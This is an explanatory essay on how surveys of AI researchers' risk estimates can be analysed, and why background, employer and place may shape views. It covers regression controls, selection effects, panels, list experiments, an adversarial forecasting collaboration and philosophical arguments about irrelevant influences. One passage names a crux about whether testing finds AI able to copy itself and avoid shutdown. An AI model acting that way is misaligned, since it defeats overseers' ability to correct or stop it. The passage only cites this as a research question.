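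The figure also depends on how the team sorted replies. "Alignment and control" was a separate category, with 4.0% of respondents, and could have included people who fear losing control of AI. A broader definition of existential worry might therefore give a figure of up to 7%. The UCL survey also reached a broader population, and nobody has measured how much that contributes to the difference. A single survey that asked the same people both questions would settle this.

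Some of ESPAI's results support sceptics. Of the 671 people asked how far concerns about future AI risks are due to misunderstandings of AI research, 55% said "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". Since 58% of all respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, at least about one in eight probably gave both answers. They may think the public fears the wrong things, or the right things for bad reasons. AI Impacts accepts that researchers often seem more concerned about problems other than extinction, which is close to what O'Donovan and colleagues found.

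## How can statistical controls separate background from belief?

Even a neutrally worded survey that everyone answered could show that two groups differ without showing why. To find out, researchers usually turn to statistical control, comparing people who differ in one trait but are alike in others. This works only if they hold the right factors constant, and they often can't tell which those are from the survey answers alone.

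### A gap that disappears

Suppose a survey reaches 400 researchers in an eastern region and 400 in a western one, and each works on either language models or robotics. The table gives their average P(doom), using invented numbers.

| | Language models | Robotics | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| East | 12% (300 people) | 4% (100 people) | 10% |
| West | 12% (100 people) | 4% (300 people) | 6% |

The eastern average is four points higher overall, but eastern and western language researchers give the same average, and so do eastern and western roboticists. The gap exists only because three quarters of the eastern researchers work on language models, compared with one quarter of the western researchers.

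A regression expresses this as an equation. Let East be 1 for someone in the east and 0 for someone in the west, and let Language be 1 for a language researcher and 0 for a roboticist. Without subfield, the best-fitting equation for the averages is:

P(doom) = 6 + 4 × East

With subfield, it becomes:

P(doom) = 4 + 0 × East + 8 × Language

Here the 4 is the average for western roboticists, for whom both variables are zero. The 8 is the difference between language researchers and roboticists in the same region, and the 0 is the difference between eastern and western researchers in the same subfield. The two regional gaps are related like this:

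gap without control = gap with control + effect of subfield × difference in subfield shares

4 = 0 + 8 × (0.75 − 0.25)

Whether region influences P(doom) depends on why the regions have different mixes of subfields. If language researchers moved east because the jobs were there, subfield is a confounder, and living in the east didn't change their views. If eastern universities mainly teach language models and their students stick with what they learned, subfield is a mediator, and studying in the east raised average P(doom) by four points. The table would be identical in both cases, so an analyst would need other information, such as where people lived when they chose their subfield.

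The equation also assumes that region makes the same difference in both subfields. If eastern language researchers were three points more worried than western ones, and eastern roboticists three points less worried, the coefficient for East would be zero. Adding a variable for the combination of East and Language would reveal both gaps.

### Controlling away the effect

Familiarity with safety arguments looks like an obvious thing to control for, since people who know the arguments may give higher estimates. But suppose that working at a frontier lab raises the share of researchers who know the arguments from 20% to 60%, that knowing them adds ten points to a person's P(doom), and that lab work adds one point in other ways. The lab's full effect is then:

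1 + 10 × (0.60 − 0.20) = 5 points

A regression that controls for familiarity with the arguments would give working at the lab a coefficient of only 1, because that coefficient excludes the four points of the lab's effect that come through the arguments.

Controlling for familiarity causes a different problem if worry leads people to read about AI safety. Lab staff may hear the arguments at work whether or not they are worried, while academics may learn them mostly because they are worried. Among people who know the arguments, academics would then seem more worried than lab staff even if the two workforces held identical views overall. Familiarity would be a collider, a variable affected by both workplace and worry, and controlling for it could even reverse the sign of the lab's effect.

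Traits that people had before they took the job, such as age or place of first degree, are safer controls because the job can't have caused them. For traits acquired later, the analyst can at least publish the results with and without the control.

### When everyone in the sample has published

Restricting a survey to authors at top venues can create a false link in a similar way. Suppose that 30% of 1,000 academics and 30% of 1,000 company researchers are worried about AI. Half of the academics publish at a top venue whatever they think about AI, because universities reward conference papers. At companies, 30% of the unworried researchers publish there but only 10% of the worried ones do, because the rest post their safety work on web forums or keep it inside the company. A survey of the published researchers would then find that 30% of the academics were worried, but only 12.5% of the company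 researchers.

The survey would reach 500 academics, 150 of them worried (30%), and 240 company researchers, 30 of them worried (12.5%). Company researchers would look much less worried than academics, although the two groups are equally worried. Selection can also hide a real gap. If half of the company researchers were worried, the survey would reach 200 of them, 50 of them worried (25%), and they would still look slightly less worried than the academics.

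ESPAI's equal medians for industry and academia come from a sample of published authors, so a similar distortion could explain them. The rates above are invented, though, and the distortion arises only if worry affects publication more in one group than in the other. If worried people in both groups published at half the normal rate, both percentages would fall equally. No control variable can show whether this distortion occurred, because everyone in the data has published, and reweighting can't recover the opinions of people who never entered the sample.

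Surveying people who don't publish at a field's main venues would help show whether publishing there goes with particular opinions. For the NLP Community Metasurvey, Michael and colleagues received 480 completed questionnaires but reported results only for the 327 people with at least two recent papers at the field's main venues. Comparing them with the other 153 would be an easy first check, although many respondents heard about the survey through social media or personal contacts and may be unusual in other ways.

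### What changed when Zhang and colleagues added controls

In their article on ethics and governance, Zhang and colleagues used the 2019 survey of machine learning researchers to run two regressions, each relating one opinion to another. They ran each regression with and without controls for gender, place of first degree, place of work and type of workplace. One outcome was how much priority respondents thought AI safety research should have. The other was support for Google's decision to leave Project Maven, a US Defense Department project that used computer vision for military operations. Both outcomes ran from −2 to +2.

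| Outcome | Predictor | Coefficient without controls | Coefficient with controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority for AI safety research | Familiarity with AI safety, 0 to 4 | 0.100 (standard error 0.049) | 0.086 (0.047) |
| Support for Google leaving Project Maven | Support for research on lethal autonomous weapons, −2 to +2 | −0.469 (0.067) | −0.441 (0.070) |

People gave AI safety about a tenth of a point more priority for each extra step of familiarity with it, and the controls reduced this difference by 14%. The controls reduced the link between views on weapons and views on Project Maven by 6%. So a shared region or sector isn't the main reason for either link. But the controls are coarse. They treat everyone working in Asia alike, for example, and leave out politics.

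Adding controls moves the familiarity coefficient from 2.04 to 1.83 standard errors from zero. It therefore falls below the conventional significance cut-off of 1.96, although the estimate barely changes.

Gender mattered more than familiarity in the same regression. Men rated the priority of safety research 0.48 points lower than women and others did, while the difference between the lowest and highest levels of familiarity was about 0.34 points. Only about two dozen of the 284 people in the regression were not men, so the size of the gender gap is very uncertain.

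The regional gap in forecasts from the same survey did not shrink when more controls were added. In their forecasting article, Zhang and colleagues modelled the logarithm of the number of years until respondents expected HLMI to have a 50% chance of existing. With controls for gender and years since graduation, the coefficient for a first degree from Asia rather than North America was −0.472. It was −0.495 after they added citations, workplace, conference, question format, familiarity with AI safety and expected effect of HLMI. The last two could be mediators, but including them evidently had little effect on the estimate.

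The article's text wrongly describes question format as the only significant predictor in the full model. The table of results also marks the coefficient for education in Asia as significant at the 5% level. The text also wrongly reports the logarithms as percentages. Since e^−0.495 is about 0.61, researchers educated in Asia expected a wait 39% shorter, not 49%, with a 95% range from 4% to 61%. Asking for years instead of probabilities shortened the expected wait by 43%, not 57%.

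### How much opinion varies between labs

For a trait with many categories, such as employer, one number can summarise how much the categories matter. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of all variation that lies between groups:

ICC = variance between labs ÷ (variance between labs + variance within labs)

Suppose the true average P(doom) of different labs has a standard deviation of 3 points, while answers within each lab have a standard deviation of 12 points. Squaring these gives variances of 9 and 144, so the ICC is 9 ÷ (9 + 144), or about 6%, similar to the strongest background traits in the NLP Metasurvey. The ICC is also the correlation between the answers of two random colleagues from the same lab. The same formula applies to regions.

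Estimating the ICC takes many people per lab, because a survey doesn't observe a lab's true average, only the average of those who answered:

variance of observed averages = variance between labs + variance within labs ÷ people per lab

With ten people per lab, the variance of the observed averages is 9 + 14.4 = 23.4, and the 14.4 is noise, more than half of the total. Even if every lab had the same true average, the observed averages would have a standard deviation of 3.8 points. An analyst can subtract the expected noise, but the resulting estimate of the real differences is very uncertain. For real differences to make up 80% of the variance, the survey needs 64 people from each lab.

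Even a survey of thousands of people wouldn't show how much staff views differ between labs in general, because there are so few frontier labs. With five labs, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation between labs runs from about 0.6 to 2.9 times the measured value. This uncertainty matters less when comparing only two specific labs, such as Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Small groups and repeated tests

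When a survey gives people different questions, few people in each subgroup answer any one of them. Zhang and colleagues showed each respondent only five of the organisations on their list, so just nine people with a first degree from China rated their trust in DeepMind. Their average was 1.60 out of 3, compared with 1.31 among 27 people with US degrees, and chance could easily produce that gap. Small groups can still be enough to detect a very large difference. Trust in the Chinese government averaged 1.30 among 14 people with Chinese degrees and 0.14 among 27 with US degrees, a gap of nearly seven standard errors.

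Controls make the problem worse. Two genders, four places of degree, four places of work and two types of workplace make 64 combinations, so a regression with 284 people has an average of between four and five people per combination. Many combinations must be empty or nearly empty. The regression makes up for the missing data by assuming that each trait adds the same amount whatever a person's other traits are, which may be wrong.

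Testing many traits also produces false positives. To guard against them, Zhang and colleagues used Holm's method, which sorts the results by p-value, the probability of a result at least that extreme if there were no real effect. With 16 tests, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05 ÷ 16, the next below 0.05 ÷ 15, and so on until one fails.

Zhang and colleagues report that no effect in their forecasting regressions, including that of question format, would remain significant after this correction. The question-format effect has a p-value of roughly 0.0035, but with 16 coefficients in the full model, the threshold is about 0.0031. The effect is almost certainly real, though, because ESPAI also found it using randomly assigned wordings. A regional gap that fails the same test could be just as real. A survey team studying region or employer would do better to name those few tests in advance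 than to test everything and correct afterwards.

### How strong would a hidden cause have to be?

Researchers can't control for a confounder they didn't measure, but they can calculate how strong it would have to be to explain a gap between groups. In the example of the invented regions, an unmeasured factor that adds ten points to P(doom) would have to be 40 percentage points more common in the east to create the whole four-point gap. Readers can then judge whether any such factor is plausible.

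A hidden factor accounts for the whole correlation between two opinions if its own correlations with them, multiplied together, equal that correlation. After the controls, the correlation between views on autonomous weapons and on Project Maven is roughly 0.35 in size. A hidden factor would need a correlation of about 0.59 with each opinion to account for this, since 0.59 × 0.59 is about 0.35. No background trait in the NLP Metasurvey had a correlation above 0.25 with any opinion, and a factor correlated at 0.25 with both opinions would account for a correlation of only 0.06. A general attitude to the military might be correlated strongly enough, but that is not really a background trait.

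The link between familiarity with AI safety and giving it priority is much more fragile. The correlation is about 0.11 after the controls, so an unmeasured factor that correlates at 0.33 with both would fully explain it. An early interest in the long-term future could plausibly be such a factor.

### Do groups use the same scale?

Regression can't correct for differences in how groups use a rating scale, because those differences affect every answer. *A Hard Test of Individual Heterogeneity in Response Scale Usage* gives the example of an economy that seems moderate to a Yemeni and destitute to a Kuwaiti. King, Murray and colleagues (2004) introduced anchoring vignettes to deal with this problem in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*. Respondents rate themselves, then rate several imaginary people on the same scale. Everyone reads the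 same descriptions, so systematic differences in the ratings of the imaginary people show how respondents use the scale.

A survey could ask respondents to rate their own concern about AI from 1 to 5, along with the concern of two fictional people described in vignettes. Ana thinks AI will cost some people their jobs but sees no larger danger. Ben thinks there is a small chance that AI kills most people this century, and has changed his research because of it. One respondent rates Ana 2, Ben 5 and herself 4. Another rates Ana 1, Ben 2 and himself 3. Her rating of herself is higher, but he is more concerned, because he places himself above Ben and she places herself below Ben.

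The simplest correction replaces each self-rating with its position among the vignettes. With two vignettes there are five positions: below Ana, level with Ana, between them, level with Ben, and above Ben. The woman gets a 3 and the man a 5. With J vignettes there are 2J + 1 positions.

The correction can reverse a result. In 2002, King and colleagues asked 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. Mexico had recently voted out its ruling party in an election widely seen as fair, yet the Chinese respondents reported having more say than the Mexicans did. After the correction, the Mexicans ranked higher. About 40% of the Chinese respondents had rated their own say below that of an imaginary man who could not vote, believed that no one in government cared about his lack of clean water, and suffered in silence.

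The method depends on two assumptions. People must apply the scale to themselves as they do to the characters in the vignettes. This assumption would fail if a researcher called himself "slightly concerned" to sound sober but called Ben "very concerned" for holding the same opinion. Everyone must also understand each description the same way, so vignettes can't fix a question that means different things in different languages, such as one about "AGI" in English and Chinese. They would be most useful for rating questions, such as ESPAI's on how much concern a danger deserves. King and colleagues usually use five to seven vignettes, which is a lot to ask of busy researchers, but they developed a statistical model that needs vignette answers from only some respondents.

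### Testing economists for camps

Economists have long had a reputation for dividing by university, with Chicago more inclined to trust markets and Harvard and MIT to favour government intervention. Gordon and Dahl (2013), in *Views among Economists*, tested this on a panel of 41 economists from seven leading US departments, who had given their opinions on 80 statements about policy. Their study is a useful model for studying experts' views on AI risk because they asked several different questions that people often confuse.

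The first step was to check whether the panellists differed by more than chance. Some went against the majority, or called themselves uncertain, far more often than random variation would explain.

Graduate school, current department and cohort (years since the PhD) did not predict who dissented. About a quarter of all answers were "uncertain", and men were about 8 percentage points less likely than women to give that answer. The amount of research on a question mattered much more. On questions with a large academic literature, uncertainty was 25 points lower and open dissent 8 points lower.

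Gordon and Dahl also compared all 820 pairs of panellists, because people can dissent equally often without agreeing with each other. They measured how strongly each pair's answers correlated, after allowing for how people usually answered each question, and tested whether pairs with a shared trait agreed more.

| Shared trait | Extra correlation between the pair's answers | Standard errors from zero |
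|---|---|---|
| Same graduate school | +0.008 | 0.6 |
| Same current university | +0.008 | 0.5 |
| Same gender | −0.018 | 1.4 |
| Both from the youngest cohort | −0.028 | 1.7 |
| Both from the oldest cohort | −0.057 | 1.9 |
| Same field of expertise | +0.038 | 2.3 |
| Both worked in Washington for the same party | +0.068 | 1.8 |

Training at the same school made almost no difference to whether two economists agreed. Shared expertise had the clearest link to agreement, perhaps because the two economists knew the same evidence. But each economist appears in 40 pairs, so the pairs aren't independent, and ordinary standard errors may make the results look more precise than they are.

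Finally, Gordon and Dahl searched for clusters of respondents without using their backgrounds, and found only three or four people who differed from everyone else. On questions that might split supporters of free markets from critics of them, the answers were consistent with everyone having the same chance of giving each response.

Economists with Chicago PhDs rated their confidence about 1.5 points higher on a ten-point scale than those with Berkeley PhDs. A similar difference among AI researchers would be easy to mistake for a difference of opinion, because more confident people tend to give probabilities closer to 0% or 100%.

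A later analysis of the same panel reached a different conclusion. In *Consensus, Polarization, and Alignment in the Economics Profession*, Van Gunten, Martin and Teplitskiy (2016) used principal component analysis on a larger set of questions and found a dimension running from support for free markets to support for intervention. Economists' positions on it were related to their department and political party, and those with similar co-authors tended to have similar positions. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a camp. A search for clusters can find none when people are spread along a continuous scale, even if their average positions differ by department.

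Van Gunten and colleagues also point out that the panel's organisers made economists look united by including many textbook statements that nearly all of them accept. In *Mapping Economists' Belief Spaces Using Survey Data*, Van Gunten reports that more representative surveys of American economists from 2000 and 2011 also show a free-market dimension alongside broad agreement. He warns that dividing people into subgroups can make such a pattern disappear if the division produced the correlation. An analyst who sorted AI researchers into worried and unworried camps and then looked only within each camp could miss the link between beliefs that separates the camps.

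The pairwise test would be easy to repeat on the NLP Metasurvey, in which everyone responded to the same statements. Its 327 respondents form 53,301 pairs, enough to show whether two people from the same country, job sector or career stage agree more often than two who share none of these. Testing individual labs the same way would require a survey that recorded each person's employer.

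## What would show that a workplace or a place changes minds?

Even if a survey did find that colleagues at one lab agree with each other more than would be expected by chance, it would not show whether the lab had changed their minds or hired people who already agreed. Comparing new recruits with long-serving staff would not settle this either. Suppose 30% of a lab's new recruits are worried about AI, compared with 46% of staff who joined five years ago. The lab may have persuaded 16 of every 100 recruits. Or it may have persuaded no one, but half of the 70 unworried recruits left, so 30 of the remaining 65 are worried. Or the lab may have hired a larger share of worried people five years ago than it does now.

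### Toxicologists and nuclear waste

Research on older technologies had the same problem. *Intuitive Toxicology* (Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic, 1992) used a 1988 survey to compare how members of the US Society of Toxicology and the public viewed basic ideas about chemical risk, including how well animal studies predict harm to people. Toxicologists were sharply divided about animal studies, and those in industry, academia and government gave different answers.

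Later surveys in other countries also linked toxicologists' views to their employer. In Britain, *Evaluating Chemical Risks* found that toxicologists in industry viewed chemicals more favourably than those in academic jobs. *Intuitive Toxicology II*, by Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, linked Canadian toxicologists' judgements to their affiliation, gender and general outlook on society.

The repeated finding is unlikely to be a fluke, but each survey questioned its toxicologists only once, so it can't show whether their views came before their jobs. People who think the public exaggerates the danger of pesticides are more likely to accept a job at a pesticide company, but working there may also lead people to that view. The link with general outlook in the Canadian survey is weak evidence of selection, since people probably form much of their outlook before their first job, although a job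 could change that too.

In *Politics and Scientific Expertise*, Barke and Jenkins‐Smith (1993) surveyed 1,011 scientists and engineers about environmental risks, especially nuclear waste. Life scientists saw greater risks from nuclear energy and its waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did. Independently of research field, scientists at universities or in state and local government saw greater risks than those who worked for federal organisations or private laboratories, or as business consultants.

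Comparing scientists in the same field accounts for the possibility that private laboratories employ more physicists and fewer biologists, but their views could still differ by workplace because physicists who distrust nuclear power avoid those laboratories.

These gaps may not run in the same direction in AI either. Toxicologists in industry viewed chemicals more favorably than other toxicologists did, but company researchers in the 2023 ESPAI gave the same median risk of extinction as academics. Some frontier lab staff are among the most alarmed people in the field.

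### Asking the same people again

A panel survey asks the same people the same questions more than once. The 49 researchers who answered in both 2016 and 2019 formed a very small panel. The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a much larger one, which *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes as a monthly survey of the general public and of experts, including computer scientists, economists and technologists. Superforecasters also take part.

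The panel's first repeated question ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, about nine months after panellists first answered it in the summer of 2025. They forecast how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. The table gives the results from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), along with the share of each group that expected AI to have a positive effect on the US over the next 20 years.

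| Group | Average level, 2025 | Average level, 2026 | Change | Expect a positive effect on the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 | 57.5% |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 | 69.8% |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 | 42.0% |

The gap between experts and superforecasters halved, from 0.36 to 0.17 levels, while the gap between experts and the public grew slightly. Median dates for AGI were also similar, at 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

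About a quarter of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times changed their forecast a lot, with 15% raising it and 11% lowering it by more than one level. The averages don't show most of this movement because the increases and decreases partly cancel out. Some of the movement is noise, because few people who work out a forecast from scratch twice will reach the same number.

The repeated question was about how much AI will matter, so the answers can't show whether anyone became more afraid of it. The panel's next wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, covered the danger. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that experts and superforecasters thought a major AI-driven harm event more likely than not by 2050. Experts put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe much lower, at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, according to the institute's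 *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). Asking the same people the same questions in 2027 would show who had changed their mind about the danger.

These results compare experts with superforecasters and the public, not company staff with academics. The institute could make the second comparison, because the panel includes both scientists and people from industry. But the panel probably has too few people who change sector to reliably detect the effect of moving. If 5% of the 264 moved between universities and companies in a year, that would be 13 people. If a person's P(doom) typically drifts by ten points in a year for unrelated reasons, the effect of moving would have to be about eight points for the panel to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

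Panels have other weaknesses. People drop out, perhaps because they no longer believe AI is dangerous and have lost interest. Answering questions about AI every month may also change how people think about it, which would make panellists less and less like their colleagues.

### When people change jobs

A panel with enough job changes could separate selection from the effect of an employer. Imagine that academics who later join companies have an average P(doom) of 9% before the move and 14% two years after it. Over the same period, the average among academics who stay rises from 5% to 7%. The calculation is:

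effect of moving = (movers after − movers before) − (stayers after − stayers before)

3 = (14 − 9) − (7 − 5)

The movers' worry rose by five points. It also rose by two points among the academics who stayed, perhaps because of the news, so the apparent effect of the company is the other three. The movers were already four points more worried than those academics before they left, which is selection. Those four points and the company's apparent three make up the seven-point gap at the end.

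The calculation assumes that movers would have changed as much as stayers had they stayed. That assumption often fails because of when people move. A researcher's P(doom) might stay at 5% for years, jump to 12% after a frightening test result, and lead her to join a safety team six months later. Comparing a survey from before the test result with one from after the move would wrongly attribute the seven-point rise to her new employer. Monthly surveys would reveal the error by showing that her estimate rose before she changed jobs. Even then, she might have spent those six months talking to her future colleagues, who would then have influenced her before she started.

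A better comparison group would be people who nearly moved. A training programme that turns away many good applicants could admit those near the cut-off by lottery, then survey both the admitted and the rejected for several years. The two groups should start with about the same views, so a later gap would show the effect of the programme and the career that followed it. Without a lottery, researchers could compare people just above the cut-off with people just below, although the result would apply only to borderline applicants.

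Visa lotteries could also help measure the effect of place. For years the US government drew lots to decide who could apply for H-1B visas, which let foreign professionals work for American companies. AI researchers who won should have started with similar views to those who lost, so a gap several years later would be evidence that working in the US had changed opinions. Many losers would have found another way to stay in the country, for example by taking a university job exempt from the visa cap, so the comparison would understate the effect of place.

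No published study seems to follow AI researchers through a change of employer. Field and colleagues came closest in 2025, when they interviewed four former lab researchers, but nobody had recorded the researchers' views before they joined a lab.

Public resignations are poor evidence of how working at a lab changes people's views. Suppose 100 people leave a lab in one year. While they worked there, 20 became more worried, 20 became less worried by the same amount, and 60 did not change. Five of those who became more worried publish warnings. The other 95 leave quietly, partly because people who became less worried have little reason to announce it. The public departures then suggest that working at the lab makes people more worried, even though its average effect was zero.

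### Does the name on a statement matter?

Researchers can't randomly assign people to employers, but they can randomly vary what people read. In *Who said or what said?*, Javdani and Chang (2023) asked 2,425 economists in 19 countries how far they agreed with statements by prominent economists. Without telling the participants, they randomly attributed each statement to a mainstream economist, to a less mainstream or non-mainstream figure with different politics, or to no one. The wording stayed the same, so any difference in average agreement, beyond chance, came from the name.

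Attributing a statement to a less mainstream name instead of a mainstream one lowered economists' agreement with it by roughly a quarter of a standard deviation. This effect is noticeable but small compared with economists' disagreement about the statements themselves, as the name accounts for only about 1.5% of the variance in the ratings. Yet 82% of the participants said that people should judge a statement only by its content. The effect was stronger among economists with more right-wing politics.

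Javdani and Chang interpret this as ideological bias, but agreement also fell when they removed the name. Hostility to outsiders can't explain that, so some of the effect is probably deference to famous economists. Deference can be reasonable, because a reader who knows an author's other work may understand an ambiguous sentence better, or may trust that there is evidence behind it. Javdani and Chang have since run a similar experiment on 2,735 economics students in 10 countries, and LISER's *Are economics students more influenced by source authority than argument substance?* describes an "authority bias" among them too.

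The same test would suit AI researchers, and it would not require false names. Staff of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all signed the July 2026 statement on pacing AI development. A survey could truthfully tell some people that Meta staff had signed it and others that Anthropic staff had. For a comparison of companies with universities, the team would need a claim that researchers in both had made. Suppose people rated such a claim from 1 to 5, with these results:

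| Who rates the claim | Told that company researchers made it | Told that academics made it |
|---|---|---|
| Company staff | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| Academics | 3.3 | 3.7 |

Company staff trust the claim 0.4 points more when it comes from companies than from academics, and academics trust it 0.4 points less. Averaged over both versions, company staff give it 3.8 and academics 3.5, so a gap of 0.3 remains. If everyone were told that companies made the claim, the gap would be 0.7. If everyone were told that academics made it, academics would agree slightly more than company staff.

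In everyday life, this kind of loyalty could drive opinions apart if companies and universities published different conclusions and each side believed its own. It would not widen the gap if both published the same conclusions and people read only their own side's work, because it is equally strong on both sides here.

An experiment like this can show that researchers trust their own side more, but not where the trust came from. The survey team could test recruits in their first week and again a year later to find out whether a company creates that trust.

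### Counting opinions that people hide

Anonymous surveys may not reassure staff who think their employer could identify them. A list experiment offers more protection because nobody has to say which statements they agree with. The survey team splits staff at random into two groups. One group sees four harmless statements, such as "I prefer working from home". The other sees the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "My employer should stop training more capable models". Each person reports only how many statements they agree with.

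If the first group agrees with 2.1 statements on average and the second with 2.4, the extra 0.3 must come from the sensitive statement. So about 30% of staff agree with it, though the team can't tell which ones. If only 15% agree when asked directly, about half of the people who hold the view are hiding it.

The method doesn't hide the opinion of anyone who agrees with all five statements, so survey teams choose four harmless statements that few people would either all accept or all reject. The method also assumes that adding the fifth statement doesn't change how people answer the other four.

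The main drawback is imprecision. With 500 people in each group, and answers that typically vary by about one statement, the estimate of 30% has a margin of error of about 12 points. Asking the same 1,000 people directly would give a margin of about three points. In a comparison of two labs with 1,000 respondents each, the margin on the difference would be about 18 points, so only a very large gap would be detectable.

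Nobody seems to have published a list experiment on staff at AI companies. One would help show whether Anthropic's staff signed the July statement at three times the rate of OpenAI's because more of them agreed with it or because they felt freer to sign. It could also show whether a company whose leaders talk a lot about danger has sceptics who keep their doubts private. To show how people came to hold their views, researchers would need to repeat the experiment with each year's recruits.

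### Eight weeks of argument

In the 2022 forecasting tournament, neither side persuaded the other. A smaller follow-up in April and May 2023 aimed to give the two sides more time with each other's arguments. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this follow-up as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree.

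The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Everyone had a video call with someone from the other group every two weeks, and the two groups debated on an online forum. Sceptics also read recommended material on AI risk and could question specialists, including one from DeepMind. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

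The central question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but the discussion may have caused little of the change. Three of the six said they lowered theirs because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. A third group that made forecasts over the same weeks without debating anyone would have shown how much of the change was due to the news.

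Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the deadlock. The two sides also agreed that powerful AI is likely. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%.

The two groups disagreed much more about what happens next. The concerned group's median forecast for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics also thought it would be very hard to kill everyone, but that explains only part of the gap. Their median probability that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 was still 1%, compared with 32% for the concerned group. The groups were much closer on the probability of a broader set of very bad outcomes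 over the next thousand years, with medians of 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group.

These numbers reflected different starting points. Sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned participants began from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Concerned participants also put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* objected that this greater trust need not reflect a difference in temperament, because anyone who predicts a break with history has to offer a theory of why it will happen.

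Participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates. One of the best was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Sceptics would become more worried if it could, and the concerned group would become less worried if it could not. But Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 to 21.5 points.

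This is evidence against the idea that a few weeks of good arguments can turn a sceptic into a worried researcher. Like the tournament, it is weaker evidence about the effect of years spent among colleagues. The project also recruited sceptics who had kept their low estimates through the tournament, so they were probably harder to persuade than most people.

Small shifts in belief are common in adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* found that about 34% of scholars who had taken part in one reported a change in beliefs, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated.

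Participants in both groups expected to learn a lot from whether their peers changed their minds about AI risk by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think the more likely reason is that people would take such a change as a sign of important new evidence, but people may also defer to their social circle. An experiment could help separate the two by showing people how their peers' estimates had moved, then asking some for a private answer and others for one that those peers would see. If people follow their peers mainly to fit in, the private answers should move less.

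## If background shaped a view, is the view less credible?

In 1961 the political philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate study because, he recalls in the lecture *Paradoxes of Conviction*, leaving Montreal for Europe seemed more exciting than leaving it for Massachusetts. At Oxford he learned to separate analytic truths, which hold because of what the words mean ("all bachelors are unmarried"), from synthetic ones, which also depend on what the world is like. Willard Van Orman Quine, Harvard's leading philosopher, denied that the distinction existed. Cohen worked hard at Quine's arguments and decided they were not good. But most people of his generation who had studied at Harvard agreed with Quine, and Cohen could not believe this was an accident.

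Cohen concluded that in some sense he accepted the distinction because he had gone to Oxford, which is no reason to think it sound. An AI safety researcher might realise in the same way that she would probably worry less about extinction if she had joined a robotics group. Cohen's argument that such knowledge should lower a person's confidence has three premises:

1. It is irrational to believe one thing rather than another if you know that you have no good reason to prefer it.
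2. You have no good reason to prefer it if you can't justifiably think your grounds are better than other people's grounds for the rival belief.
3. Many people can see that their upbringing or training explains why they hold one belief and not its rival, and that their grounds are no better than the other side's.

If the argument is sound, these people's beliefs are irrational. Cohen was not sure that it is sound, but he found it hard to say what is wrong with it. The argument doesn't undermine everything people learn from parents and teachers. Someone who grew up believing that the Earth is round can reasonably say that the grounds for that belief are overwhelming, even if a flat-earth family would have taught them otherwise.

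Cohen rejects the reply that people know the best case for their own side, because people on the other side can say the same. A safety researcher has heard more careful arguments for the danger than the ones critics usually attack, but a sceptical professor probably knows a more careful case against it than the researcher has ever heard.

### White's and Vavova's replies

In *You just believe that because* (White 2010), the philosopher Roger White gives the example of his belief that a friend's new baby is a boy. He believes this because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. The memory both causes and justifies the belief, so finding the cause of a belief does not by itself discredit it.

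According to *Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova, 2016), White thinks Cohen's real problem is disagreement. Intelligent people who knew the same arguments reached the opposite conclusion, and White thinks the story about Oxford adds nothing to that. If he is right, an outsider who knows that capable AI researchers disagree learns nothing more about the danger by finding out that they work in different places.

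Katia Vavova replies that an influence can be worrying even when nobody disagrees. If a dictator brainwashed a whole population, everyone would hold the same view and still have reason to doubt it. She calls an influence irrelevant if it affected a belief but does not bear on whether the belief is true. Such influences are everywhere, so she needs a way to tell the harmful ones from the harmless ones.

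In her main example, you watch a short video, read some data on pet therapy for elderly patients, and become convinced that it works. The experimenters then tell you that hidden images in the video primed half of the participants to misread the data, and that they can't reveal which half you were in. You now have evidence of a 50% chance that you misread the data. You can't dismiss it by answering that pet therapy does work and that you were lucky to see it. The experimenters might conceivably have been primed too, but they have no evidence of it, so they needn't worry.

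Vavova proposes that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken, meaning a reason that doesn't rely on the belief itself or the arguments for it. White objects to a stricter rule, under which people must have independent reason to think they are reliable. Nobody can prove their own reasoning reliable without using it, so the stricter rule would undermine nearly every belief. Vavova's rule avoids this problem because it applies only when there is evidence of error.

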